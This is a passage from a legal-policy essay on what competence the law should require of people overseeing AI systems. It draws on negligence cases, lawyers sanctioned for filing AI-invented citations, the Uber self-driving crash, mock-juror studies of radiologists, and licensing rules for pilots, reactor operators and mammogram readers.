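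Courts already know how to use this standard, which is a great advantage. In *EXP v Barker*, for example, a judge found a consultant neuroradiologist negligent for missing an aneurysm on a brain scan, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2017. Lawyers can easily find experts on how radiologists read scans. A computer's failure to detect an abnormality does not excuse a radiologist who misreads the scan.

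But this comparison ignores part of the overseer's job, which is to know where the software tends to fail. A radiologist who had never opened the supplier's instructions could meet the standard by reading scans as well as an ordinary colleague without the software. That seems too lenient if the instructions warn of a particular weakness. Missing a thin bleed may be excusable for somebody with no reason to expect one, but less so for somebody who knows that the software often misses thin bleeds in the same place. California's rule for health insurers has the same problem. Also, some AI systems do work that has no underlying profession, so there is no ordinary professional to compare the overseer with.

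### Comparing the overseer with other users of the system

A court could instead compare the person with a hypothetical competent operator of the particular AI system. A useful English precedent is *Penney v East Kent Health Authority*, a 1999 Court of Appeal decision. Screeners had reported four cervical smears from three women as negative, and all three later developed invasive cancer. The court ruled for the women. It held that the standard depended on the training and knowledge a screener needed to do the task properly at the time, and it did not expect screeners to be pathologists.

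As an operator, the night radiologist would need to know what the supplier designed the software to detect, which patients it excludes and how often it misses a bleed. They would also have to check that it had processed the right scan and remember that a missing flag does not rule out bleeding. If they treated the clean result as a diagnosis, they would fall below this standard however well they read scans.

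Somebody could do everything an operator should do and still not recognise blood on a scan. The provider would also have too much influence over the standard, because it writes the instructions. A provider worried about lawsuits might demand more vigilance than any busy department could sustain.

Comparing operators with one another also sets a poor standard if most of them trust the product too much. And after the provider releases a major update, there may be nobody with enough experience of the new version to say what competent use looks like.

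### Comparing the overseer with somebody trained in both

The third possibility is a reasonable overseer trained in both the underlying work and the system. This person would read the night scan in full and also use what is known about the software. With the product tested in Geneva, they would look again along the folds of membrane. If still unsure, they would call a senior colleague.

*Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* (Ueda, Ochiai and colleagues, 2026) argues that using AI does not reduce a doctor's duty of care but can change the expected standard. That standard may then include diagnostic skill that does not depend on AI, as well as competent oversight of the output, such as respecting the model's limits and evaluating results that conflict with the doctor's own. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that meaningful oversight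 requires real competence and "epistemic independence", not just a person formally in the loop.

The weakness of this comparator is that few such people exist yet. A court would have to construct one from the evidence of different experts, and could easily end up with somebody who reads scans as well as a senior neuroradiologist and understands the software as well as its developers, a standard nobody on the rota would meet.

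The law could sensibly require only the knowledge of the software that a hospital could reasonably teach from the instructions and its own records. Then the overseer trained in both seems the best of the three comparators, because it is the only one that covers the whole job and it fits the five abilities in Article 14(4), several of which concern the system itself. If the hospital never provided the training, the rule in *FB* would make the hospital liable for the missing knowledge. Small hospitals can choose not to use a system they cannot staff, so the rule is less harsh on them than it may seem.

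### No settled custom

Whichever comparator a court chooses, it will often find no established way to oversee a new system. One hospital may tell its radiologists to ignore the software until they have read the scan, while another shows them the software's result first. Both practices may be too new for a responsible body of opinion to have formed.

*The T.J. Hooper* suggests an answer, because Hand did not need a custom to find the tug owners careless. A court can weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would probably prevent. With the weakest system in the Stockholm study, about one unflagged scan in 54 contained a bleed. If a full reading takes five minutes longer than a glance, radiologists would spend about four and a half extra hours for each chance to find a bleed the system had missed. That seems a small burden compared with permanent brain damage. The comparison is rough,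 since some of those bleeds would have done no harm and the extra reading keeps other patients waiting, but an expert could refine it with the hospital's own figures.

Courts can also measure skill against written guidance. In *Brady v Southend University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2020), the High Court used standards from the Royal College of Radiologists when it considered how certain a radiologist's report should have sounded. For AI, courts could use the provider's instructions and the EU's technical standards in a similar way. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes how harmonised standards turn state-of-the-art techniques into accepted practice. But the draft EU standard on human oversight may be more useful for judging the display an overseer was given than for judging how well they interpreted it.

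Using AI may eventually become customary, as carrying radios on ships did. Tambone and colleagues propose the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which a validated tool is established, accessible and integrated enough that people can reasonably expect professionals to consider it. A hospital might then have to explain why it had no bleed detector, but that would not mean radiologists could rely on the detector alone.

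### Overseeing a system better than oneself

The comparators assume that a competent person can recognise the system's mistakes. That is reasonable for the night scan, because the Geneva residents found more bleeds than the software did. But AI systems are improving quickly, and at some tasks they already outperform the people who might check them. Ueda and colleagues ask whether experts can justifiably overrule such a system, and warn that a doctor who does so and harms a patient could face significant liability.

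An overseer can create almost as many errors as they correct. Suppose a system is right in 9,800 of 10,000 cases, and its overseer catches half of the 200 errors but wrongly overturns 1% of the correct results. The overseer corrects 100 errors and creates 98, so the total falls by only two. If the overseer wrongly overturned more than 100 correct results, the total would rise.

The severity of errors matters as well as their number, since a false alarm may lead to one extra scan while a missed bleed can leave someone unable to live independently. A weaker overseer can still be useful if they make different mistakes from the machine. But the overseer's ability to tell which results to distrust matters most.

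Andrew Selbst, an American law professor, doubts that negligence law can deal well with people who use AI systems. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), he argues that users often cannot foresee the specific errors a system will make and have limited capacity to monitor it. Both points make it hard to say that a particular user was careless. Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, add that users who cannot understand how a system reached its result may find it difficult or impossible to recognise and correct its errors.

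These objections are weaker when the overseer can check the result against other evidence. The night radiologist did not need to know why the software had passed the scan, because the images were available to read. The supplier's warning also made a missed bleed foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted which one. The objections are much stronger for a system that predicts something like whether a borrower will default in five years. A loan officer can check that the income figure is correct, but cannot compare the score with what the borrower will later do.

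Price, Gerke and Cohen, who also write on American health law, were more cautious in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Doctors who follow the usual standard of care are generally safe from liability, so they have an incentive to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. For the missed bleed, that incentive is useful because it favours a full reading. But if a system is better than the doctors using it, the same incentive could lead them to reject good advice, and they would still have a legal defence.

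Courts could more fairly judge an override by the reasons for it. If the radiologist overruled a very accurate system because movement had blurred the scan, or because the patient belonged to a group the instructions excluded, a court should accept that as competent even if the software turned out to be right. A vague feeling would be a poor reason. Ueda and colleagues want medical societies to write guidelines on when doctors may justifiably intervene, which would give courts a firmer standard. Where no individual could plausibly spot the errors, it makes more sense to judge the deployer on how it monitors the system's results over many cases.

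### Hindsight

An expert witness who knows where to look will quickly find a thin white line, and may sincerely believe that anyone competent would have seen it.

English courts try to control hindsight by dividing the question into three. *Penney* requires a judge to decide first what was on the slide, then whether a screener exercising reasonable care could have failed to see it, and finally whether a reasonably competent screener, aware of what a careful one would have seen, could have treated the slide as negative. The judge may use hindsight to establish what was on the slide, but not to decide what a competent screener would have noticed.

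*Brady* shows how much an expert witness's experience can matter. A radiologist reported that a mass in a woman's abdomen was most likely dead fatty tissue. The judge concluded that it had probably been an infection, partly because of what happened to her months later, but found that the report was not negligent. He preferred the hospital's expert, who saw the suspected condition three or four times a year, to the patient's expert, who had seen it three times in a career. In a case about an AI system, an expert who has never worked with that system may be equally unconvincing.

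In *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017), Mr Justice Kerr was reluctant to apply *Bolam* to such a case. He pointed out that two opposing experts on a misread sample cannot both be right, whereas two doctors who prefer different treatments can. He still followed *Penney* because it bound him. A judge applied the same approach to a spinal scan in 2024, according to *Anna Hughes successfully represented the defendant NHS Trust*, a note by 2TG, the barristers' chambers that acted for the hospital.

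In the night radiologist's case, the court would first find that the scan showed a three-millimetre bleed. It would then have to ask whether a competent reader would have seen the bleed at three in the morning, with the same queue and the same clean result from the software. Leaving out the software would make the task look easier than it was. But the clean result should not excuse a failure to look, because the radiologist's job included resisting its influence.

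Experts could make this exercise more reliable by showing the scan to several on-call radiologists, mixed in with other scans and without revealing the outcome. The patient's case would be much stronger if nearly all of them found the bleed, but if only half did, it would be hard to call the miss incompetent. Even this test would probably overstate how well radiologists perform on call, because they would know they were being tested and would have no patients waiting.

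## How people who relied on automated output have been judged

Courts have had few chances to apply these rules to doctors who oversee AI, but they have dealt with many lawyers who filed AI-generated material without checking it. Arizona also prosecuted the safety driver of a self-driving test car after a pedestrian died. For doctors, the most direct evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public act as jurors.

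### Lawyers who filed invented cases

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. Roberto Mata sued an airline over an alleged knee injury from a serving cart, and the airline argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for helpful precedents, and it made some up. Schwartz cited them in a March 2023 filing. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases.

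The airline's lawyers soon reported that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz and LoDuca did not withdraw the filing. When Judge Kevin Castel ordered copies, they sent excerpts that ChatGPT had also invented. Schwartz had searched for one of the decisions and failed to find it, but did not tell the court. He did not admit what had happened until late May.

Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. But federal court rules require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they file anything, which in his view makes them responsible for ensuring its accuracy. Because he had raised sanctions himself, he could impose them only if he found bad faith, which is more than carelessness. He found it in LoDuca's failure to make any inquiry, in Schwartz's silence about his failed search and in false statements by both men. He ordered the two lawyers and their firm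 to pay a joint penalty of $5,000, and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He said the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had owned up promptly.

LoDuca's position was closer to an overseer's than Schwartz's was. He had to approve Schwartz's work, and he signed it knowing that Schwartz was unfamiliar with the relevant law. Castel distinguished between an inadequate inquiry, which may simply be unreasonable, and no inquiry, which supports a finding of bad faith. A similar distinction could separate a radiologist who reads a scan too quickly from one who signs the report without opening the images.

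Schwartz testified that he thought ChatGPT was a kind of super search engine and did not believe it could invent cases. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) attributes the lawyers' trust partly to automation bias. Castel did not punish the misunderstanding itself. Schwartz could have avoided the penalty without knowing anything about language models if he had looked up each case and left out those he could not find.

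### The English High Court's duty to check

The English High Court took a similar view two years later in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a judgment on two cases. In one, a pupil barrister (still in training) cited five non-existent cases in a claim about emergency housing. She denied using AI to prepare the claim but could not coherently explain where the cases had come from. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

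In the other case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a client claiming £89.4 million did his own legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it. Eighteen of the 45 citations put before the court were to cases that did not exist. One of the fake decisions was attributed to the judge dealing with the application.

The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports or the National Archives' database of judgments. They have the same duty when somebody else did the research. The court compared this with a lawyer's responsibility for work by a trainee or for information from an internet search. A tribunal had suggested that users could ask an AI tool not to answer when it is unsure, but the court doubted that this would materially reduce the risk.

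Neither lawyer faced contempt proceedings. The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* had not known the citations were false, and contempt requires more than negligence. The barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, but the court decided against them because she was very junior and apparently working beyond her competence, and because proceedings against her alone could not examine the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her the work. The court referred her, the solicitor in *Al-Haroun* and the solicitor who ran the law centre to their regulators.

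The court asked the barristers' regulator to consider whether the barrister's supervisors had followed the rules and whether she was competent to do work at that level. Her chambers disputed her claim that they had supervised her poorly. The court also asked the solicitors' regulator to examine what the head of the law centre had done to satisfy himself that she was competent for the job. These questions resemble the one that Article 26(2) of the AI Act raises for a hospital, but the court left them for the regulators to answer.

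The judges also found that there was plenty of professional guidance on AI but that it had not been enough. In future cases, they expect to ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners have taken practical measures to make sure their lawyers comply.

### How much a lawyer must know about the tool

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, comes closer to a competence standard. The opinion is advisory, but state regulators often follow the association's model rules. It advises lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what their particular AI tool can and cannot do, but doesn't expect them to become experts. How much they need to check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants AI summaries of a large set of contracts could first read some in full and compare them with their summaries. If those summaries are accurate, the lawyer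 may not need to read the rest.

That approach would suit many overseers because it ties the amount of checking to the tool's measured performance. But although the lawyer in the example tests the tool, nobody tests whether the lawyer would notice a bad summary.

By 2026, American courts were reluctant to excuse lawyers who pleaded ignorance. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, decided that February, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief she had drafted with AI and not properly checked. Her evasive answers to the court counted against her. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) cites *Fletcher* as evidence that courts can punish unverified AI output under existing duties. It adds that the outcome depends on the facts. In *United States v. Cohen*, for instance, the court imposed no sanctions because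 it did not find bad faith.

Restrepo and colleagues argue that technological competence for lawyers now includes a practical understanding of how the software can fail, in addition to checking its output. In their simplified mathematical model of a chatbot, the output is correct legal analysis at first and then switches to a fabricated case. A lawyer who checked only the first few paragraphs would grow more confident just before the mistake.

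The argument about false confidence is persuasive, but the mathematics doesn't add much to it. The researchers chose the numbers that represent each type of content, and the model leaves out most of what a real system contains. It illustrates how such a switch could happen, but a lawyer cannot use it to identify which citation in a particular brief is false. The resulting advice, to verify every citation, quotation and holding, is largely what the courts already require.

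Courts can ask for so little technical knowledge because it is easy to check whether a cited case exists. The council's solicitor in *Ayinde* discovered that five cases could not be found without knowing how the citations were produced. It is harder to check whether a real case supports the argument. Many of the real cases cited in *Al-Haroun* did not support it, and only someone able to understand a judgment could have noticed.

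A radiologist's authoritative source is the scan, and reading it is the difficult part of the job. The lawyers' duty would require the night radiologist to look at the images independently of the software's result, but it would not settle how well the radiologist had to read them.

### The Uber safety driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the driver's seat was Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and the system and take over if the system failed. Uber gave its safety drivers about three weeks of training and banned them from using phones while the car was moving. It had put two people in each car until a few months before the crash, when it cut this to one.

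The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US but does not decide liability, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The system gave Vasquez an audible alert only about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

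Vasquez had spent about a third of the journey looking away from the road. Her phone was streaming a television talent show, though her lawyers later said she had only been listening to it. The board concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her.

The board also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. Managers could have reviewed video of the drivers but seldom did. The board listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there as further factors.

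Prosecutors treated the driver and the company differently. In March 2019, the county attorney handling the case announced, with little explanation, that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the driver, for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

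The difference does not show that Uber was blameless, because crimes by companies are often difficult to prove. Uber had also quickly reached a civil settlement with members of Herzberg's family. Civil courts can divide responsibility, as a Florida jury did between a driver and a carmaker in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Still, the only criminal sentence in the Uber case went to the person with the least control over how the system worked.

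The case does little to establish how skilled a safety driver must be. Tempe police concluded that Vasquez could have avoided the collision by watching the road, which any ordinary driver can do. A more demanding standard might have required her to know that the software handled people outside crosswalks badly, and to watch for them. Her plea did not depend on whether she knew this or whether Uber had told her.

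The board's criticism of Uber is probably more useful for a competence standard. Three weeks of training can teach somebody to take over a car, but it cannot keep them alert through months of uneventful driving. An employer that knows this has to take other measures, such as monitoring drivers or shortening their shifts.

### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

In 2025, Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues ran an experiment on a situation close to the night radiologist's. In it, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed abnormality. The abnormality was a brain bleed for about half of them and lung cancer for the rest. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the story and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the percentages who sided with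 the patient.

| Version of the story | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often it does so | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and participants learned how often its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

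Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which participants judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case, but participants judged it most harshly when the AI had caught the abnormality. Bernstein warned that missing something the AI finds could be legally worse than missing it without any AI.

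In one version of the night radiologist's case, the software also missed the bleed. Participants who read this version were about evenly split, and the small difference from the version without AI could easily be due to chance. The software's failure therefore did little by itself to excuse the radiologist.

Information about error rates had a larger effect, at least for the brain bleed. When participants learned how rarely the AI was wrong in clearing a scan, only about a third sided with the patient. This is partly reasonable, because a bleed that a good detector misses may be unusually hard to see. But the radiologist was there to catch the bleeds the AI missed, so it would be odd if a low error rate became a general excuse for missing them. Which error rate the jury hears also matters. For the weakest of the Stockholm systems, the patient's lawyer would want to quote the share of bleeds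 it missed, while the radiologist's lawyer would want to quote the share of unflagged scans that contained a bleed, which was far smaller.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. The 282 participants read about a patient with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

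In one version, the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, and 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. The 74.7% is close to the 72.9% from the similar version in 2025, which is some evidence that the earlier result was not a fluke, although the same team ran both experiments.

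Participants were more forgiving of the radiologist who read the scan twice, presumably because that radiologist had taken more care, though the experiment did not explore their reasons. Missing the bleed twice, despite a warning from the software, could also suggest less skill.

A hospital might decide to require two readings of every scan. But the second reading would take time from other patients. AJMC (2026), a news outlet on managed care, also notes that nobody knows whether a second reading reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality, as it did in the scenario.

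The results may also discourage radiologists from overruling the software. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI are too severe, and that patients face unnecessary follow-up tests and anxiety as a result. This matters for oversight because an overseer has to reject the false alarms that bleed detectors raise.

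### Earlier experiments on following AI advice

Older research suggests the same. In March 2020, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer presented about 2,000 American adults with the case of a woman with ovarian cancer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times higher. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

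Doctors who gave the standard dose received an average rating of 5.77 when they followed the AI's advice and 4.55 when they went against it. For doctors who gave the higher, unusual dose, the ratings were 5.09 and 3.87. Going against the AI therefore lowered the average rating by 1.22 points at either dose, more than the 0.68-point reduction for giving the unusual dose.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study with new American participants in 2023 and found the same pattern, but a much weaker effect. With the dose held constant, going against the AI lowered the score by only 0.42 points. Attitudes may have changed, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. Either way, the earlier figure now looks too high as a guide to what jurors would do.

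Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed experts. The physicians were more lenient than the American public, but they also considered rejecting standard advice less reasonable than accepting it. Relying on experts may therefore not remove the pressure to agree with the machine. However, the physicians all came from academic hospitals and may not be typical of court experts.

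These experiments measured first reactions to short written stories. Real jurors would hear from opposing experts and discuss the case with one another. An expert who explained why the AI's advice did not suit the particular patient could change the result considerably.

### Diligence or competence?

Almost everyone in the court cases failed because they did not make the checks their job required, which is a lack of diligence rather than competence. Schwartz, LoDuca and the solicitor in *Al-Haroun* were all able to look up a case, and Vasquez was able to watch the road. Better knowledge of AI might have made them more careful, but they could have avoided the harm without it.

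Competence mattered more when authorities looked at the people and organisations around the individual. The High Court asked who had judged the pupil barrister ready for the work, and the accident investigators faulted Uber for how it managed its drivers. Deployers are responsible for both matters, but overall they were treated less severely than the individuals. The law centre paid the same £2,000 as its barrister, and Uber faced no charges.

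The mock-juror experiments are closest to the missed bleed, and they did not test competence either. The researchers varied what the AI had found, what participants knew about its error rates and how many times the radiologist looked at the scan, but not the radiologist's skill. The experiments therefore don't show how much a good record of catching the software's mistakes would have helped in court.

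If the hospital's logs showed that the night radiologist had opened the scan for ten seconds, the patient would have a strong argument by analogy with the lawyers' cases. Those cases would help little if the radiologist had read the whole scan carefully and still missed the bleed. The court would then have to rely on *Bolam* and *Penney*, and on experts' opinions about what a competent reader would have seen.

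Diligence is also easier to prove than skill. Schwartz's ChatGPT history and the streaming records from Vasquez's phone showed what each had been doing, but few workplaces keep comparable records of skill. A hospital guided by these decisions would probably log how long each scan stayed open and ask for a second reading. Both measures could help it in court, but neither would identify a radiologist who studies every scan carefully but cannot recognise a thin subdural bleed.

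## What licences require in other safety-critical jobs

Unlike a court, a licensing body must decide whether people are competent before they start work, so it needs requirements that an examiner or inspector can check. The night radiologist has a medical licence and a certificate in radiology, but neither covers the bleed detector. In several other jobs, people need separate permission for the equipment they use, and they keep that permission only while they stay in practice.

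### Pilots and reactor operators

An ordinary pilot's certificate does not cover every aircraft. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements* requires the captain of a large or jet-powered aeroplane to hold a type rating, a qualification for one type of aircraft. Pilots earn it by passing a practical test. *Pilot certification and qualification requirements for air carrier operations* (2013), a rule from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, extended the requirement to first officers, the airline pilots who fly beside the captain. First officers must ordinarily also have 1,500 hours of flying experience.

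Passing the test does not make a pilot fully independent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, new airline pilots start under the supervision of a check pilot, an experienced colleague who assesses them, and must complete 100 hours flying that type of aircraft within 120 days. At least one of the two pilots on a flight must normally have 75 hours on the type, so an airline cannot normally pair two newcomers. The Code's *Pilot qualification* rule requires pilots who have not flown recently to satisfy a check pilot again, including by performing a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. Its *Proficiency checks* rule requires captains to pass a check every year, with a further check or simulator course within six months.

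A reactor operator's licence is even narrower. Under *Operators' Licenses* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a person to operate specified controls at a specified plant. The written examination samples 14 topics, including how control and safety systems fail. The operating test combines a walk through the plant with a practical session, usually on a simulator. Applicants must wait two months to reapply after a first failure, six months after a second and two years after each later one.

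A US reactor operator's licence expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the employer. The operator must repeat a requalification programme at least every two years and pass an operating test every year. These were the rules in July 2026, when the NRC (2026) proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing. Its announcement listed no changes to operators' licences.

### Readers of mammograms

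For doctors who read mammograms (breast X-rays), regulators rely mostly on counting cases. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality standards* require them to read 960 examinations every two years, an average of 480 a year. The English breast screening programme's guidance for image reading, *Breast screening*, sets a minimum of 5,000 cases a year, more than ten times that average, with at least 4,000 of them from screening. Two people read every screening mammogram, and each reader should be the first to read at least 1,500 cases.

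Neither number is obviously right. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) reports that the English figure originally came from expert opinion. The study examined three years of records for 759 readers in England, 42% of whom read fewer than 5,000 cases a year. Readers with 10,000 cases a year called back 4.5% of women for further tests, compared with 5.8% for readers with 2,000, but both groups found about the same number of cancers per thousand women.

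Practice may therefore reduce false alarms without helping readers find more cancers. Even the effect on false alarms is uncertain, because the better readers may have taken on more work. The study also did not count cancers that both readers missed and that were discovered later. A case count is easy to inspect, but it only indirectly measures the ability to catch what others miss.

### Surgeons who use robots

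No US regulator issues a separate licence for robotic surgery. A state licenses the surgeon, the FDA clears the robot, and the hospital decides whether to grant the surgeon "privileges", meaning permission to perform a particular kind of operation there. Hospitals commonly ask for the manufacturer's course, simulator practice and a few operations supervised by an experienced robotic surgeon. Some also require a minimum number of operations each year, but there is no national minimum.

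Hospitals can require little experience before they approve a surgeon to operate with a robot. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, a 2017 case about a manufacturer's warnings, the surgeon had performed two supervised robotic operations before operating on the patient unsupervised. A hospital that has bought an expensive robot has a financial reason to approve surgeons quickly, although it may be liable if it does so carelessly. A hospital choosing overseers under Article 26(2) of the AI Act is in a similar position.

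### Six components of a licence

The table divides the US requirements into six components. The pilot figures are for somebody who is new to flying airline jets.

| Component | Airline pilots | Reactor operators | Mammogram readers | Robotic surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry knowledge | Knowledge test and, ordinarily, 1,500 flying hours | Written examination | Medical licence, specialist certificate or three months' training, and 60 hours of education in mammography | Medical licence and usually the manufacturer's course |
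| Supervised practice | 25 hours of airline flying | Five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, at the plant or on a simulator | 240 examinations in six months | Usually a few operations |
| Test on the specific equipment | Practical test for the type rating | Plant walk-through and practical test | No test, but eight hours' training before reading a new kind of mammogram | Varies by hospital |
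| Recent experience | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | 960 examinations in 24 months | Varies by hospital |
| Fitness for duty | Medical examinations, drug and alcohol tests, and limits on hours | Medical examination every two years, and drug and alcohol tests | No specific rule | The hospital's general rules for doctors |
| Withdrawal of permission | No airline flying after a missed check until the pilot requalifies | Suspension or revocation by the NRC | No independent reading after a lapse until the reader requalifies | The hospital can restrict or end privileges |

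Entry knowledge is easiest to define when the overseer already belongs to a profession. A hospital can ask for a radiology certificate and add a course on the software. Pilots' training for night-vision goggles is a precedent for such a course, and covers the equipment's limitations, visual illusions and what to do in an emergency. The training and test would have to cover more for recruiters and other overseers with no professional certificate.

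The test on the specific equipment is probably the most useful part of a licence for AI oversight. Reactor operators must practise handling the failure of an automatic control system at least once every two years. Since 2025, US rules have also required model-specific training for aircraft with simplified flight controls, in which automation does much of the flying. For the night radiologist, the equivalent would be a set of scans with planted errors. Readers in the UK's breast screening programme already take a self-test called PERFORMS, which its organisers deliberately make difficult.

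Requirements for recent experience are harder to adapt to AI oversight. Pilots practise landing every time they land, but an overseer who accepts a correct result gets no practice at catching a wrong one. With the weakest system in the Stockholm study, a radiologist who reviewed 960 unflagged scans would see only about 18 missed bleeds, and with a very good system they might see one or none. A rule for overseers should therefore count the errors they have faced, including deliberately planted ones, as well as the hours they have worked.

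Supervised practice would work much as it does in the other jobs, and a hospital could adopt the airlines' pairing rule by never putting two people who are new to the software on the same shift. Fitness for duty matters just as much on a night shift, but because the hospital controls the rota, limits on hours would do more to ensure it than a medical examination.

A hospital can withdraw permission fairly only if it has good evidence about the individual. In England, *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* asks mammogram readers to discuss their own detection and recall rates at an annual appraisal. Most overseers will encounter far fewer software errors than a mammogram reader encounters cancers, so poor results in one year could be bad luck. A hospital would do better to respond first with retraining and a second test.

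### A competence standard for AI ethicists

European standards bodies have already written competence requirements for one AI occupation, the AI ethicist, who advises organisations on the ethical and social risks of AI systems. CEN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), a draft known as prEN 18274, has since become a full European standard. EVS's Estonian edition of the same title (2026) has been in force since 17 August 2026. Its catalogue entry does not link the standard to any EU directive or regulation, so it does not appear to be one of the standards meant to support the AI Act.

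The draft defines competence as a demonstrated ability to apply knowledge, skills and attitudes to achieve "observable results". It divides the ethicist's job into eleven competences, such as impact assessment and ethics-based auditing, and lists the outcomes, knowledge and skills for each. Ethicists show their knowledge through qualifications and experience, and their skills by being able to do the work. The draft was intended as the basis for a certification scheme.

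However, the draft sets no levels of proficiency. A certifier would know that an ethicist must be able to audit an AI system, but not how many problems a competent auditor should find. Article 26(2) has the same gap. It matters less for ethicists, because under the draft they advise and the organisation's leaders decide. It matters more for the radiologist, who has to decide about a scan within minutes, when nobody else might look at it before the patient goes home.

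A standard for overseers could still use the draft's format, listing "interpreting the output" as a competence and describing the expected outcome, and add a pass mark. A separate draft from CEN-CENELEC (2026) sets out profiles of AI professionals and compares them with lay and professional users. The night radiologist would probably count as a professional user, so the standard cannot assume that overseers work in AI.

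### When an update should trigger a new test

A type rating is useful because an aeroplane changes slowly, but a provider may update an AI model every month, and the overseer may see no difference on the screen. A hospital that gave each of its 30 radiologists a two-hour test after every monthly update would lose 720 radiologist hours a year.

The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) explains how manufacturers apply to have new or modified aircraft evaluated, so that the regulator can recommend training and checks. If a variant differs enough from the type pilots already know, they take "differences training", which can leave out subjects the regulator considers unnecessary. At nuclear plants, operators must know about changes to the plant's design and procedures, and a simulator that trainees use for their required control exercises must reproduce the reactor's latest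 fuel load.

For AI, overall accuracy doesn't reliably show whether an overseer needs retraining. The software in Geneva missed 53 of 331 bleeds. Suppose an update reduced that to 40, but 15 of those were bleeds that the old version had caught, mostly in one part of the brain. The software would now catch 88% of bleeds instead of 84%, yet a radiologist who had learned where the old version failed would have no reason to check that part of the brain more closely. Before releasing an update, the provider could run both versions on the same scans and report the errors that only the new one makes.

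The following events should trigger some form of retesting:

- The new version makes a kind of error that the old one rarely made. Overseers should take a short test that includes such errors.
- The provider changes the threshold for raising a flag, the display or the meaning of an output. Overseers should practise with the new version and then take a short test.
- The hospital starts using the system on different patients or with a different scanner. It should first check the system's accuracy locally, then retest overseers if the errors have changed.
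- The overseer's job changes, for example because the hospital starts relying on them to review only flagged scans. This calls for a full test.
- The overseer returns after a long absence, or an audit finds an unusual number of missed errors. They should work under supervision before taking the test again.
- A year has passed since the last test, because many small updates can add up to a large change.

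An update that only fixes a security flaw would need no test if the provider had confirmed that the outputs were unchanged.

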